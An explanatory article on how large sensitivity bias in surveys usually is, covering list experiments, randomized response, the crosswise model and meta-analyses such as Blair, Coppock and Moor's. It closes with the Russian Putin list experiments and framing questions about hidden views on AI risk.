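# How large sensitivity bias in surveys usually is, and what that implies for hidden views about AI risk

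## What is sensitivity bias and how can it be measured?

Sensitivity bias is the error in a survey result that arises when some people don't answer a sensitive question truthfully. For example, people underreport drug use and claim to have voted when they didn't. If 5% of a profession tell a pollster that they disagree with its prevailing view, readers can't tell from that figure alone whether there are few dissenters or many who mostly kept quiet.

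People may hide two kinds of views about AI risk, the danger that advanced artificial intelligence does serious harm. Some may worry more than they admit, which is hidden alarm. Others may hide that they disagree with their colleagues or political allies about the risk, which is hidden dissent, whether they are more worried or less. An ordinary poll can't refute the claim that a very large number of people hide such views. But since 1984 survey researchers have run hundreds of experiments on how far answers to sensitive questions depart from the truth. They usually find a gap of a few percentage points, with larger gaps on certain subjects. How far we can rely on that finding depends on what the experiments measure.

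### The definition, and the errors it leaves out

The definition comes from three political scientists, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*. Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. The prevalence, π, is the share of the population for whom the true answer is yes. A direct question, meaning an ordinary survey question whose answer can be tied to the respondent's record, produces a reported share, r. Sensitivity bias is the difference

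δ = r − π

so far as that difference arises because the question is sensitive. A negative δ means underreporting: too few people claim the view or behaviour. A positive δ means overreporting. If 10% of a company's staff dissent and 5% say so, the bias is −5 percentage points. Many researchers speak of "social desirability bias" instead, but that term covers only the wish to look good. Someone who fears prison or the sack has a different motive for the same false answer.

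The definition assumes that each respondent already has a true answer. This is a safe assumption for facts, such as whether a person took a bribe. It is less safe for opinions on a subject the respondent has barely considered, because someone who forms a view only when asked has no other view to hide.

Memory errors can make r differ from π even without sensitivity bias. In the American election study of 1952, 74% of respondents reported voting, while official turnout was 63%. Some nonvoters may have lied out of embarrassment. Others may have mistaken their memory of voting in an earlier election for this one, and promising them privacy would not correct that mistake.

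Nonresponse can also make dissent look rarer than it is, even if nobody lies. If 20 people in 100 dissent and five of the 20 decline to answer, the survey finds 15 dissenters among 95 respondents, or 16% instead of 20%. Nonresponse can differ greatly between question formats. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, cite a 1994 American survey in which 6.5% of people gave no answer to a direct question about affirmative action, while nobody skipped an indirect version. On taboo subjects, such refusals may well be a symptom of sensitivity. Blair, Coppock and Moor accept this, but their comparisons assume that refusals are equally common under both formats, so surveys where the rates differ need separate treatment.

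Within the answers that people do give, two kinds of falsehood are possible. The false negative rate is the share of people who deny the sensitive answer among those for whom it is true. The false positive rate is the share who claim it among those for whom it is false. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, use tax evasion as their example: the false negative rate is the share of evaders who say they are honest, and the false positive rate is the share of honest taxpayers who say they evade. With these two rates, FNR and FPR, the bias becomes

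δ = (1 − π) × FPR − π × FNR

In the company where 10% dissent, a false negative rate of one half gives the −5 points if nobody falsely claims to dissent. If 5.6% of the other staff did falsely claim it, the two errors would cancel and the bias would be zero, even though half the dissenters would still be hiding their views. A validation study can separate the two rates because it checks each answer against a record of the truth. No such record exists for sincere opinions, so researchers have to rely on indirect questions.

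### The list experiment

An indirect question hides each person's answer but still lets a researcher estimate how common the sensitive answer is in the group. The best-known format is the list experiment, or item count technique, which Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in a 1984 dissertation. Respondents report only how many items on a list apply to them, and a random half see one extra, sensitive item.

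The political scientist Eric Kramon used a version with two sensitive items after Kenya's 2007 election, in a nationally representative survey of 1,927 people. Interviewers read the control group four things that might have happened during the campaign. Politicians had put up posters nearby, the respondent had followed the campaign in the newspaper almost every day, had met a politician to discuss his or her candidacy, or had talked about the campaign with a chief or other traditional leader. A second group heard the same four and a fifth, that the respondent had received money from a party or politician. For a third group the fifth item was that such money had decided the respondent's vote. Everybody gave a number and nothing else. Blair, Coppock and Moor reprint the counts:

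| List heard | People reporting one item | Two items | Three items | Four items | Five items | All people | Mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 622 | 1.730 |
| List with "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 653 | 1.934 |
| List with "money influenced my vote" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 569 | 1.965 |

The control mean is (290 × 1 + 235 × 2 + 72 × 3 + 25 × 4) / 622 = 1,076 / 622 = 1.730. People were assigned to lists at random, so the four harmless items should average about 1.73 in every group. Having taken money adds one to a person's count, so the second group's surplus, 1.934 − 1.730 = 0.204, estimates the share who took money, about 20%. The third group's surplus is 0.235.

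The same survey also asked about both matters directly, and the supplement to *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* gives the results. Of those who answered the first direct question, 23.0% said that they had received money. This is 2.6 points above the list estimate, which has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 4.9 points, so there is no detectable bias. Only 7.6% said that money had influenced their vote, which is 15.9 points below the list estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 26 points below.

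If the list figure is right and nobody confessed falsely, then about two-thirds of the people whose vote the money decided denied it (15.9 of every 23.5, the false negative rate), and about one in six of the people who answered no did so falsely. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2014), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, start from the problem that a direct question alone cannot distinguish people with nothing to admit from people who will not admit it, since both answer no.

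Taken literally, the two list estimates imply that more voters were swayed by money (23.5%) than received any (20.4%), which is impossible. Chance errors of around five points on each figure could easily explain this, and Kramon's chapter, *Electoral Clientelism in Kenya*, puts both at about 20%. If the true share is 20%, the bias on the second question is closer to −12 points than −16, which is still large and still contrasts with the first question. Respondents seem to have admitted quite freely to taking money but been much less willing to admit that it influenced them, so in this survey the sensitivity lay more in the particular admission than in the subject of vote buying.

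### What the arithmetic assumes

The subtraction gives the right answer only under two assumptions. The first, "no design effects", is that adding the sensitive item does not change how many of the other items a person reports. That number need not even be truthful, as Blair and Imai point out. It only has to be the same with and without the extra item. The second assumption, "no liars", is that people count the sensitive item truthfully. Write Y(0) for the count a person would give on the short list, Y(1) for the count on the long one, and Z for the true sensitive answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). Together the assumptions amount to

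Y(1) = Y(0) + Z

Design effects are easy to imagine when the items are attitudes. The first list experiment in political science, part of a 1991 American survey, asked how many of several things made people angry or upset. The control items were a higher gasoline tax, million-dollar salaries for athletes and corporate pollution, and the sensitive item was a black family moving in next door. Respondents who compare the items may find the gasoline tax less upsetting when the sensitive item is on the list. Others may give a total closer to zero to distance themselves from the sensitive item.

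Respondents are most likely to lie when their true count is at one end of the scale. A Kenyan to whom all five items applied could not report five without revealing that they had received money. Twelve people in the "received money" group did report five. Others in their position may have said four, and each of them would have biased the estimate downward. Researchers call this a ceiling effect. It cannot have been large here, since only 4% of the control group reported all four harmless items. A floor effect matters when the embarrassing answer is no, as with voting, because a count of zero reveals that the respondent did not vote.

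Blair and Imai devised a test for design effects. Without such an effect, an extra item can raise a person's count by at most one and can never lower it, so the share of people who report one item or fewer should not be higher on the long list than on the short one. In Kenya, that share was 47% on the short list and 36% on the long list, which added "received money". The 11-point gap is an estimate of the share of people to whom exactly one harmless item applied and who had also taken money. The same method gives an estimate for every combination of harmless count and sensitive answer, and a clearly negative estimate would point to a design effect. The Kenyan counts produce no negative estimates for either item.

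*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a double list experiment, in which each respondent answers two different lists and the sensitive item appears on one of them. A test for design effects found none on either list, but passing such checks is only mildly reassuring. The estimate still differed by 6.7 points depending on the order of the lists, with a confidence interval from −3.6 to 17.2. That difference may be chance, or it may be a sizeable order effect that the sample was too small to estimate precisely.

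The "no liars" assumption is harder to check. According to *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022), no statistical check is feasible, because the researcher sees neither a person's answer to the sensitive item nor the truth. Aronow and colleagues partly address this by also asking everyone the direct question. Among people who answer yes, the mean for the long list should be exactly one higher than for the short list, and a different result means that some assumption has failed. But the test covers only people who admit to the sensitive item when asked directly, not those who may be hiding it. If some of those people also lie on the list, the list estimate is too low and underreporting is greater than measured.

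Whether respondents lie depends a good deal on what they are afraid of. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish three worries: material consequences, such as a fine or a lost job; what others will think; and one's image of oneself. A list experiment can relieve the first two. Unless a respondent's count is at either end of the scale, neither the interviewer nor an employer who later obtained the data could work out that person's answers. But respondents have to understand this and believe it. A list does not relieve worry about self-image, because a man who cannot admit to himself that he sold his vote will leave that item out however private the count is. It also does not help people who find any mention of a subject intrusive, because the long list contains the same words as the direct question. Kao and Lust's *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying* examined a list experiment in three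 countries and found that respondents gave up the list's privacy more than half the time by revealing their answers to the items.

Interpreting "direct minus list" as sensitivity bias also requires that both questions word the sensitive item the same way, that they go to the same kind of people, and that neither affects answers to the other. Blair, Coppock and Moor suggest that readers who doubt any of these assumptions treat the difference as a measure of how much the two formats disagree.

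### Randomized response and the crosswise model

Randomized response, which Warner proposed in *Randomized Response* (1965), uses a chance event that only the respondent sees to conceal their true answer. In a version that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, people flip a coin in private, answer truthfully if it lands heads and say yes if it lands tails. If 20 out of 100 people say no, all 20 must have got heads. About 50 people should have got heads, so about 30 of them truthfully said yes, which puts the prevalence at about 60%.

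The crosswise model replaces the coin with a harmless statement that is true of a known share of people. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2020) explains it with a question from Costa Rica, which paired willingness to bribe a police officer over a traffic ticket with the statement that one's mother was born in October, November or December. Respondents said only whether exactly one statement was true, or whether both or neither were. If a quarter of mothers were born in those months and 65% of respondents choose "both or neither", the share willing to bribe, π, solves 0.25π + 0.75(1 − π) = 0.65, so π = 20%.

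The crosswise question has the advantage that neither answer is the safe one, whereas in the coin version people can avoid suspicion by answering "no". Both formats, like the list, are harder to follow than a plain question, and confused answers can distort the result.

### Combining many studies

A single list experiment settles little when its standard error is around five points, so researchers pool them. Blair, Coppock and Moor pooled 264, each with a direct question to compare, using what statisticians call a random-effects meta-analysis. The model has two layers. A study's estimate, y, differs from the true bias in that study, δ, by sampling error of size σ. The true biases themselves differ from one setting to the next, scattering around an average μ with a standard deviation τ:

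y ~ Normal(δ, σ) and δ ~ Normal(μ, τ)

Laws, poverty and local custom vary from country to country, and the Kenyan survey found two quite different gaps among the same voters. A simpler model, which assumes that the true bias is the same in every study, would therefore be hard to defend for vote buying.

Each study's weight in the average is 1/(σ² + τ²). More precise studies get more weight, but the weights are more equal when τ is large, because even a very large survey in one country provides information about only one setting.

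The results come with two intervals that should not be confused. The credible interval is the range that probably contains the average bias, μ. The predictive interval is the range that probably contains the true bias in a single new study, so it accounts for both τ and uncertainty about μ. For the 19 estimates on vote buying, the average is −8 points, the 95% credible interval is −13 to −4, and the 95% predictive interval is −25 to +8. These figures imply a τ of about eight points. Both of Kramon's estimates, +2.6 and −15.9, fall outside the credible interval but well inside the predictive interval, so neither is surprising.

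More studies will narrow the credible interval almost without limit, but they will not shrink the predictive interval much below the spread that τ describes, because that spread reflects real differences between settings. Anyone interpreting one new survey therefore needs the predictive interval. That interval assumes the new survey resembles the ones in the pool, which is a matter of judgment for a subject the pool doesn't cover, such as AI risk.

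## How large is the bias on average?

Blair and colleagues found that where researchers suspect that people hide something, direct questions give estimates of how common it is that are on average 3.5 percentage points lower than those from list experiments. They found an average gap of about 12 points where researchers suspect that people claim too much. Other meta-analyses report averages between about 5 and 11 points, but some of those figures measure something else.

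### How Blair and colleagues assembled the evidence

They tried to find every list experiment run from Miller's in 1984 to the end of 2017. They searched Google Scholar, the preprint site SSRN and the data archive Dataverse, went through seven years of political science conference programmes, followed citations and got some data privately from other researchers. They found 487 experiments in 154 papers, and could obtain both a list estimate and a direct one for 285 of them. Dropping 21 on harmless topics left 264 experiments from 92 papers. In all 264, the researchers had predicted either underreporting or overreporting. Of the 166 experiments with enough detail for Blair and Imai's test for design effects, 160 passed.

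For the direct estimate, Blair and colleagues always used the figure that the original study reported, because picking their own from other surveys might have looked like fishing for a result. Nearly all the noise comes from the list. With 2,000 respondents and a true share of one half, the standard error is about 1.1 points for a direct question and 4.1 for a typical list experiment. The difference between the two then has a standard error of

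√(1.1² + 4.1²) ≈ 4.2 points

They sorted the experiments by the direction that researchers had predicted, whatever the result, which lets chance errors cancel in the average. With a standard error of 4.2 points, experiments with no bias at all would still show an average gap of about 3.4 points if you ignored the plus and minus signs.

### The two averages

All figures except the counts are in percentage points.

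| Predicted direction | Experiments | Average bias | 95% credible interval | 50% predictive interval | 95% predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underreporting | 196 | −3.5 | −5 to −2 | −11 to +4 | −26 to +19 |
| Overreporting | 68 | +12 | +8 to +15 | +3 to +20 | −13 to +36 |

The averages are fairly precise, but the bias on a single new question could be almost anywhere from large to zero. Both of the wider predictive intervals extend well past zero, so on some questions the bias is probably in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected.

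Blair and colleagues describe sensitivity biases as "typically smaller than 10 percentage points", although the average for overreporting is 12. The description holds overall because three-quarters of the experiments concern underreporting. Weighting the two averages by the number of experiments gives a bias of just under 6 points in the predicted direction. Blair and colleagues also calculated eight separate averages by subject and predicted direction, and seven are below 10 points. The exception is professed support for authoritarian governments, at +14, and those 21 experiments make up almost a third of the overreporting group. Still, "typically smaller than 10" describes the overreporting group poorly, since the middle half of its biases probably runs from 3 to 20 points.

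Whether a bias counts as underreporting or overreporting depends on how the pollster words the question, because any yes-or-no question can be turned around. If some dissenters on a company's staff pretend to agree with the others, a survey will undercount disagreement and overcount agreement by the same number of points. So the averages don't show that people exaggerate more than they conceal, and neither average is automatically the right one to apply to hidden dissent about AI risk.

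The two groups differ partly because they cover different subjects, and perhaps also because of the list format. Suppose list estimates miss a few yes answers whatever the question, perhaps because some people count carelessly. The estimates would then be too low, which would hide part of any underreporting and add to any overreporting. A loss of about four points on every question would turn equal biases of eight points into averages of about −3.5 and +12. This is only a conjecture, but it is a reason not to treat 3.5 points as a safe estimate of concealment.

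The direction of the bias can also be hard to guess. Researchers at the University of Osaka found that 45.1% of respondents in Japan agreed that the mass media are harmful to society when asked directly, compared with an estimated 29.7% in a list experiment. This suggests overreporting, though one might expect people to tone down such a harsh opinion. The 15.4-point gap is close to the average for overreporting. It would surprise anyone who had predicted underreporting, but it would still fall within the 95% predictive interval.

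When the bias is 3.5 points, the average, a direct question often estimates prevalence more accurately than a list experiment. The list does better only if the bias it removes outweighs the noise it adds. This requires a bias of more than 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or more than 3.9 with 2,000. By this standard, 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect a bias reliably. Blair and colleagues therefore caution against reading a small average as zero. They think the evidence on most subjects rules out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points.

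### Corrections to the published article

Some numbers in the text of the 2020 article differ from those above. A later note, *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, corrects ten misstated numbers and one sentence that was wrong because of them. The article's summary table was right in every case, and none of the corrections changes a conclusion.

The text gives the average for underreporting as −3, but the exact figure is −3.5, with a standard error of 1.0. For prejudice against gay and lesbian people, where researchers had predicted underreporting, the text gives +2. The correct estimate is −1.0, which has the predicted sign but is too small to distinguish from zero. Several other errors make the results look more scattered than they are. The 95% predictive interval for racial prejudice is about −5 to +13 points, but the text has −16 to +16. The correct interval for vote buying is −25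 to +8, as in the previous section, rather than −27 to +10, and the one for voter turnout is 37 points wide rather than 45. The thresholds of 5.6 and 3.9 points for preferring a list experiment are also corrected figures, but the text was off by only a tenth of a point.

### Other averages from list experiments

Two other teams pooled list experiments and found larger gaps. Li and Van den Noortgate combined 246 estimates from 54 studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (2022). Respondents were 8.9 percentage points more likely to select the sensitive item with a list than with a direct question. The article first appeared online in December 2019, so it is not really newer than Blair and colleagues' article.

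Ehler, Wolter and Junkermann (2021), in *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, analysed 303 estimates from 124 samples in 89 articles. They had presented the pooled difference between list experiments and direct questions at a workshop two years earlier, in *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Junkermann, Wolter and Ehler, 2019). It was 8.5 points, with a standard error of 1.0 and a 95% predictive interval of −11 to +28. A positive number means that the list experiment moved the estimate in the expected direction, up for things people might hide and down for things they might boast of. The researchers concluded that the list experiment works but is not reliable, because a researcher can't be sure that it will do better than a direct question the next time.

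The fair comparison for these 8.5 points is Blair and colleagues' figure of just under 6 for both groups together. The averaging method doesn't explain the remaining gap. Junkermann and colleagues tried an unweighted mean and three random-effects models, two of which account for several estimates coming from the same survey, and every result was between 8.5 and 8.6.

That leaves how the teams chose studies and how they coded the direction of bias. Both teams looked for published and unpublished work, but Junkermann and colleagues excluded papers with severe methodological flaws. They also included a variant in which people think of, say, three acquaintances and report how many of the group, themselves included, have taken cocaine. Blair and colleagues mostly coded direction from the original researchers' predictions, while Junkermann and colleagues based it on whether answering yes would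 be socially desirable.

The average also depends on which countries the surveys come from. Junkermann and colleagues found larger gaps in Africa, Asia and the Arab world, and Li and Van den Noortgate found that the gap depends on whether the culture is collectivist or individualist. A collection with more surveys from some regions will therefore have a different average, even if it is calculated the same way. We can't tell how much each of these differences contributes without comparing the two collections item by item.

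All of these averages can mislead when some respondents overstate a view and others understate it, because the opposite errors can cancel, as in the earlier example of the company's staff. Hatz and Randahl (2024) studied this problem with simulations and suggest that it could explain why some list experiments appear to fail. Blair and colleagues acknowledge the possibility, but nearly all the studies they pooled were based on the assumption that everyone's bias runs in the same direction. That assumption may suit bribery better than AI risk, where one person may play down worry among sceptical colleagues while another plays it up among alarmed ones.

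### Randomized response

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) reports two analyses. The first covers six studies in which the researchers knew from records, such as police files, that every respondent had the sensitive trait. On average, 49% of answers were wrong under the conventional methods and 38% under randomized response. The 11-point difference looks similar to the list averages, but it is a different quantity because everyone in these studies had the trait. The percentages are therefore false negative rates, and the bias they imply depends on how common the trait is.

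Suppose that 10% of a population has the trait. If 49% of those people deny it when asked directly, and nobody falsely claims to have it, the direct question has a bias of −4.9 points. If 38% deny it under randomized response, the bias is −3.8 points. A researcher who had no records and could only compare the two methods would see a gap of 1.1 points and miss most of the bias. The gap between direct and indirect answers can therefore be much smaller than the whole bias, but these denial rates rest on little evidence. The six studies averaged 157 respondents, and in two of the five that also used a conventional method, randomized response gave more wrong answers.

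The second analysis is closer to what the other teams did. It compares randomized response with conventional questions in 32 studies and 226 questions, without records of the true answers. The average difference was 0.28 on the probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on a standard bell curve. A fixed distance on that scale corresponds to more percentage points in the middle of the range than at the ends. If 50% say yes to a direct question, a difference of 0.28 implies about 61% under randomized response, an increase of 11 points. If 10% say yes, it implies about 16%, and if 5% do, just under 9%, an increase of about 4 points.

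### The crosswise model

Meta-analyses of the crosswise model disagree more. Schnell and Thomas (2023), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, pooled 141 items from 33 publications and found an average difference of 4.88, presumably in percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.56 to 5.21. That interval looks too narrow, because if the true gap varied from item to item by about ten points, as it does among list experiments, the average of 141 items would be uncertain by well over a point in each direction. The difference was larger among highly educated groups such as students than in general populations, so Schnell and Thomas doubt that the method improves surveys of the general public.

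A second meta-analysis, *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* (2021), covered 89 items and found a difference of 0.49 on the probit scale. That would raise a direct estimate of 10% to about 21%, the largest gap in any of these analyses. The difference disappeared when the direct estimate was near 50% and grew as the estimate moved away from 50%. The reviewers had used distance from 50% as a proxy for sensitivity, reasoning that people find it awkward to admit to something rare. They therefore took this pattern as a sign that the method works best for the most sensitive questions.

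Careless answering would produce a similar pattern. People who pick one of the two crosswise responses at random pull the estimate towards 50%, which inflates estimates most for rare traits and doesn't change them for traits that half of people have. Wolter and Diekmann (2021), in *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, obtained crosswise estimates of up to 15% for traits that almost nobody in their samples had, while their list estimates averaged close to zero. The sociologist Sandra Walzenbach objects to both crosswise meta-analyses because they count a higher estimate as a better one. The list averages rest on the same assumption, but the crosswise averages deserve the least weight because random answers can inflate them.

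### The averages on one scale

To make these results easier to compare, the last column of the table shows the indirect estimate that each average would imply if 10% of people said yes to a direct question about something they might want to hide.

| Meta-analysis | Indirect format | Evidence | Average gap | Indirect estimate if 10% say yes directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair and colleagues, underreporting only | List experiment | 196 experiments | 3.5 points | 13.5% |
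| Li and Van den Noortgate | List experiment | 246 estimates | 8.9 points | 19% |
| Junkermann and colleagues | List experiment | 303 estimates | 8.5 points | 18.5% |
| Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, with records | Randomized response | 6 studies | 11 points fewer false denials | 12% |
| Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues, without records | Randomized response | 32 studies | 0.28 probit | 16% |
| Schnell and Thomas | Crosswise model | 141 items | 4.88 | 15% |
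| *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior* | Crosswise model | 89 items | 0.49 probit | 21% |

On this scale, the averages imply that between a sixth and a half of the people whom an indirect question detects would not admit to the view or behaviour when asked directly. For the list experiments, the result depends heavily on adding a fixed number of points. Junkermann and colleagues also describe their 8.5 points as a 28% improvement on direct questioning. If the same percentage increase, rather than the same number of points, applies to a rarer view that 10% of people admit to directly, the estimate rises to about 13% instead of 18.5%. The pooled results don't settle which method is right, and the choice matters most for views that few people admit to.

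These collections are also several years old, and their most recent literature search dates from March 2021. A wide-ranging 2025 review by Bursztyn and colleagues reports studies individually and gives no pooled average.

These averages come from questions that researchers already suspected of drawing false answers. A list experiment needs about 14 times as many respondents as a direct question to reach the same precision, so researchers rarely run one without such a suspicion, and the meta-analyses excluded topics that nobody considered sensitive. The average bias across all survey questions is presumably smaller. The randomized response studies give some support for this. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues had four raters score each topic from 0 to 4 for how strongly people would be tempted to give a socially desirable answer. The average gap was 0.20 on the probit scale for topics rated 1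 and 0.40 for those rated 4. Applying any of these averages to a question about AI risk therefore assumes that respondents find it about as sensitive as the topics studied, such as drug use, vote selling and prejudice.

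## Which subjects show a large bias, and why?

Sensitivity bias seems to be largest when pollsters ask people about a government that could punish them. List experiments suggest that people in authoritarian countries overstate their support for the government by about 14 percentage points on average, and that voters in developing countries understate vote buying by about 8 points. The average bias is close to zero for questions about racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice, where many researchers expected it to be large. Fear of a particular person or institution explains part of this pattern, but recent work in Russia suggests that the list format produces some of the largest gaps between list estimates and direct answers.

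### The estimates by subject

The table shows the averages that Blair and colleagues calculated for each subject, with the corrections from *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*. All figures except the counts are in percentage points.

| Subject | Predicted direction | Experiments | Average bias | 95% credible interval | 95% predictive interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian governments | Overreporting | 21 | +14.2 | +7 to +21 | −14 to +42 |
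| Criticism of authoritarian governments | Underreporting | 13 | −8 | −16 to 0 | −31 to +16 |
| Vote buying | Underreporting | 19 | −8.4 | −13 to −4 | −25 to +8 |
| Voter turnout | Overreporting | 10 | +7 | −1 to +14 | −12 to +26 |
| Racial prejudice | Underreporting | 9 | +3.8 | −2 to +9 | −5 to +13 |
| Religious prejudice | Underreporting | 12 | −1 | −7 to +4 | −12 to +9 |
| Prejudice against gay and lesbian people | Underreporting | 16 | −1.0 | −8 to +6 | −22 to +20 |
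| Acceptance of gay and lesbian people | Overreporting | 5 | −1.8 | −19 to +14 | −31 to +27 |

The credible interval clearly excludes zero for only two subjects, support for authoritarian governments and vote buying. The interval for criticism of such governments ends at zero, and the one for turnout just includes zero. On average, respondents admitted to slightly more racial prejudice in direct questions than the lists implied, which is the opposite of the expected direction.

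The most extreme results on authoritarian governments are far from these averages. The political scientist Kirill Kalinin analysed a March 2015 survey in Russia in which 89.5% of respondents told the interviewer they approved of President Putin's work. The list estimate was 46.2%, a gap of +43 points. Keith Weghorst found that 41.6% of respondents openly agreed that the political opposition must sometimes use violence, while the list estimate was 86.3%, a gap of −45 points. Only 247 people took part in Weghorst's comparison, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −65 to −25.

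Kalinin's figure looks doubtful beside another from the same month. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports a March 2015 survey by the same pollster, the Levada Center. When asked directly, 88% of respondents said they supported Putin, almost the same as in Kalinin's survey, but the estimates from the two lists were 79% and 80%. The two teams' list estimates differ by more than 30 points, or about five standard errors. That is too much for chance, so the difference must come largely from how each team built its list.

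The largest gap in the collection, which Blair and colleagues set out study by study in their supplement, almost certainly comes from a fault in the list. In that experiment, 96.0% of respondents said they had been aware that an election was taking place, but the list estimate was 37.1%. It is hard to believe that most respondents were unaware of the election and lied about it.

The supplement also seems to count two vote-buying experiments twice, one from Nicaragua and one from Honduras. Each appears under two papers, with identical results and sample sizes. Both gaps are large, at −22 and −18 points, so counting each experiment once would move the average for vote buying from −8.4 to about −7.

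These subjects cover only 105 of the 264 experiments, and some of the other experiments found gaps as large as the Russian ones. In a survey of 160 auctioneers about six kinds of professional misconduct, such as inventing bids, the list estimates were on average 25 points higher than the direct ones. Among 1,063 college athletes, 5.7% admitted to taking a banned drug when asked directly, while the list estimate was 39.4%. Twelve comparisons on people's attitudes to their work, such as how much they value meaningful public service, suggest overreporting by an average of 21 points. So people who don't live in a police state may still misreport heavily when their professional standing is at stake. However, these studies depend on the same list format, and nobody has checked their answers against records.

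### Four conditions for bias

Blair and colleagues explain the differences between subjects with what they call a social reference theory. They propose that a person's answer suffers from sensitivity bias if and only if four conditions hold:

1. The respondent has a social referent in mind, meaning a person or body whose reaction matters to them. It can be the interviewer, a spouse, an employer, the state or the respondent's own conscience.
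2. The respondent thinks that this referent can learn the answer, either exactly or roughly.
3. The respondent has a belief about which answer the referent prefers. The preferred response may be no answer at all.
4. The respondent expects that any other response will have a cost for themselves or for someone else. The cost may be embarrassment, a fine, prison or violence.

Since bias requires all four, removing any one should be enough to get honest answers. The theory also implies that no topic is sensitive in itself. A respondent may hide a racist opinion from one interviewer and show it off to another, which would bias the answers in opposite directions.

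Sensitivity bias depends on what respondents believe about a survey, and people taking the same survey often believe different things. Interviewers for Afrobarometer, a series of face-to-face surveys in Africa, end by asking respondents who they think sent the interviewer. Some say the government, others a university, a political party or a private company, and a few say God. The share who name the government varies greatly from country to country. Two people who hear the same question about corruption may therefore have different ideas of what could happen to them if they answer honestly.

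Questions about authoritarian governments fit the four conditions best. Citizens are likely to think of the state when a stranger asks about the president, they can't be sure that their answers will stay private, they know from propaganda which answer the state prefers, and they may go to prison for giving the wrong one. The theory also predicts the directions of the bias in the table, with people overstating their support and understating their criticism.

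Vote buying fits fairly well, but the referents vary. It is illegal in most places, so a voter may fear prosecution. Voters have little reason to fear this where the authorities rarely enforce the law, and the political scientist Cesi Cruz suggests this is one reason direct questions in the Philippines showed little bias. Other voters may not want the interviewer to think they are poor enough to sell a vote. The politician who paid may also want silence, and may stop paying people who talk. Estimates for individual countries range from about −24 to +5 points, which may be partly because there are so many possible referents.

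People risk less by admitting that they didn't vote. Whether somebody voted is a public record in many countries, so few respondents have reason to hide it from the state. They are more likely to worry about looking like a bad citizen to the interviewer, to relatives within earshot or to themselves. A list experiment can't relieve that last worry, so it may miss some of the bias. Comparing answers with voting registers is a better test of turnout questions.

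The ten turnout experiments allow a rough test of the theory. Two come from Kalinin's study of Russia's 2012 presidential election and show overreporting of 21 and 16 points. The other eight show average overreporting of only about 3 points.

The difference fits the theory if Russians think the state expects them to vote, while voters elsewhere have less to fear. A flaw in Russian list experiments that makes every estimate too low could also explain it.

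The theory has a weakness, because researchers rarely measure the beliefs it depends on. If a bias fails to appear, a defender can always say that respondents expected no harm from answering honestly. Blair and colleagues recommend asking respondents about those beliefs, and some researchers have tried to change them in experiments. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites studies in which Chinese respondents gave answers that were no more politically correct after learning that a survey was affiliated with the Communist Party. Perhaps they weren't afraid of the party, or already assumed that it could see any survey.

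### Support for the governments of Russia and China

The +14.2 average comes from 21 experiments, 14 in Russia and seven in China. Some of the items have little to do with supporting the government, and one of the largest gaps, 37 points, is for a Chinese item stating that people should own their houses forever. The average is therefore weak evidence about authoritarian countries in general, and later work casts doubt on how much of it is sensitivity bias even in Russia.

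In each survey, Frye and colleagues asked roughly 1,600 Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, adding Putin's name for some of them. In 2015, the lists put support for Putin 5 to 9 points lower than direct questions did, and the team concluded that his support was mostly sincere. When they repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the gap was 9 to 23 points. Russia had become more repressive in the meantime, so the wider gap might seem to show that many more people were hiding their opposition.

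But the team also ran placebo experiments, which use the same format with a name that few Russians would be afraid to praise or criticise. The names were Fidel Castro, the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate. The team also ran lists with Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, whose supporters had an obvious reason to hide their support.

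| Survey | Name added to the list | Direct question | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88% | 79–80% | +8 to +9 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | +9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | +19 to +23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | +22 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | +21 to +23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | +22 |
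| June 2021 | Grudinin | 30% | 18% | +12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | +21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | +14 |

Russians in 2021 appeared to exaggerate their support for Castro as much as their support for Putin. Frye and colleagues think the more likely explanation is artificial deflation, a tendency to count fewer of the items as a list gets longer, whatever the items are. In 2022 they tried control lists of statements, such as being satisfied with one's income, in case the politicians' names had caused the problem. The apparent exaggeration grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

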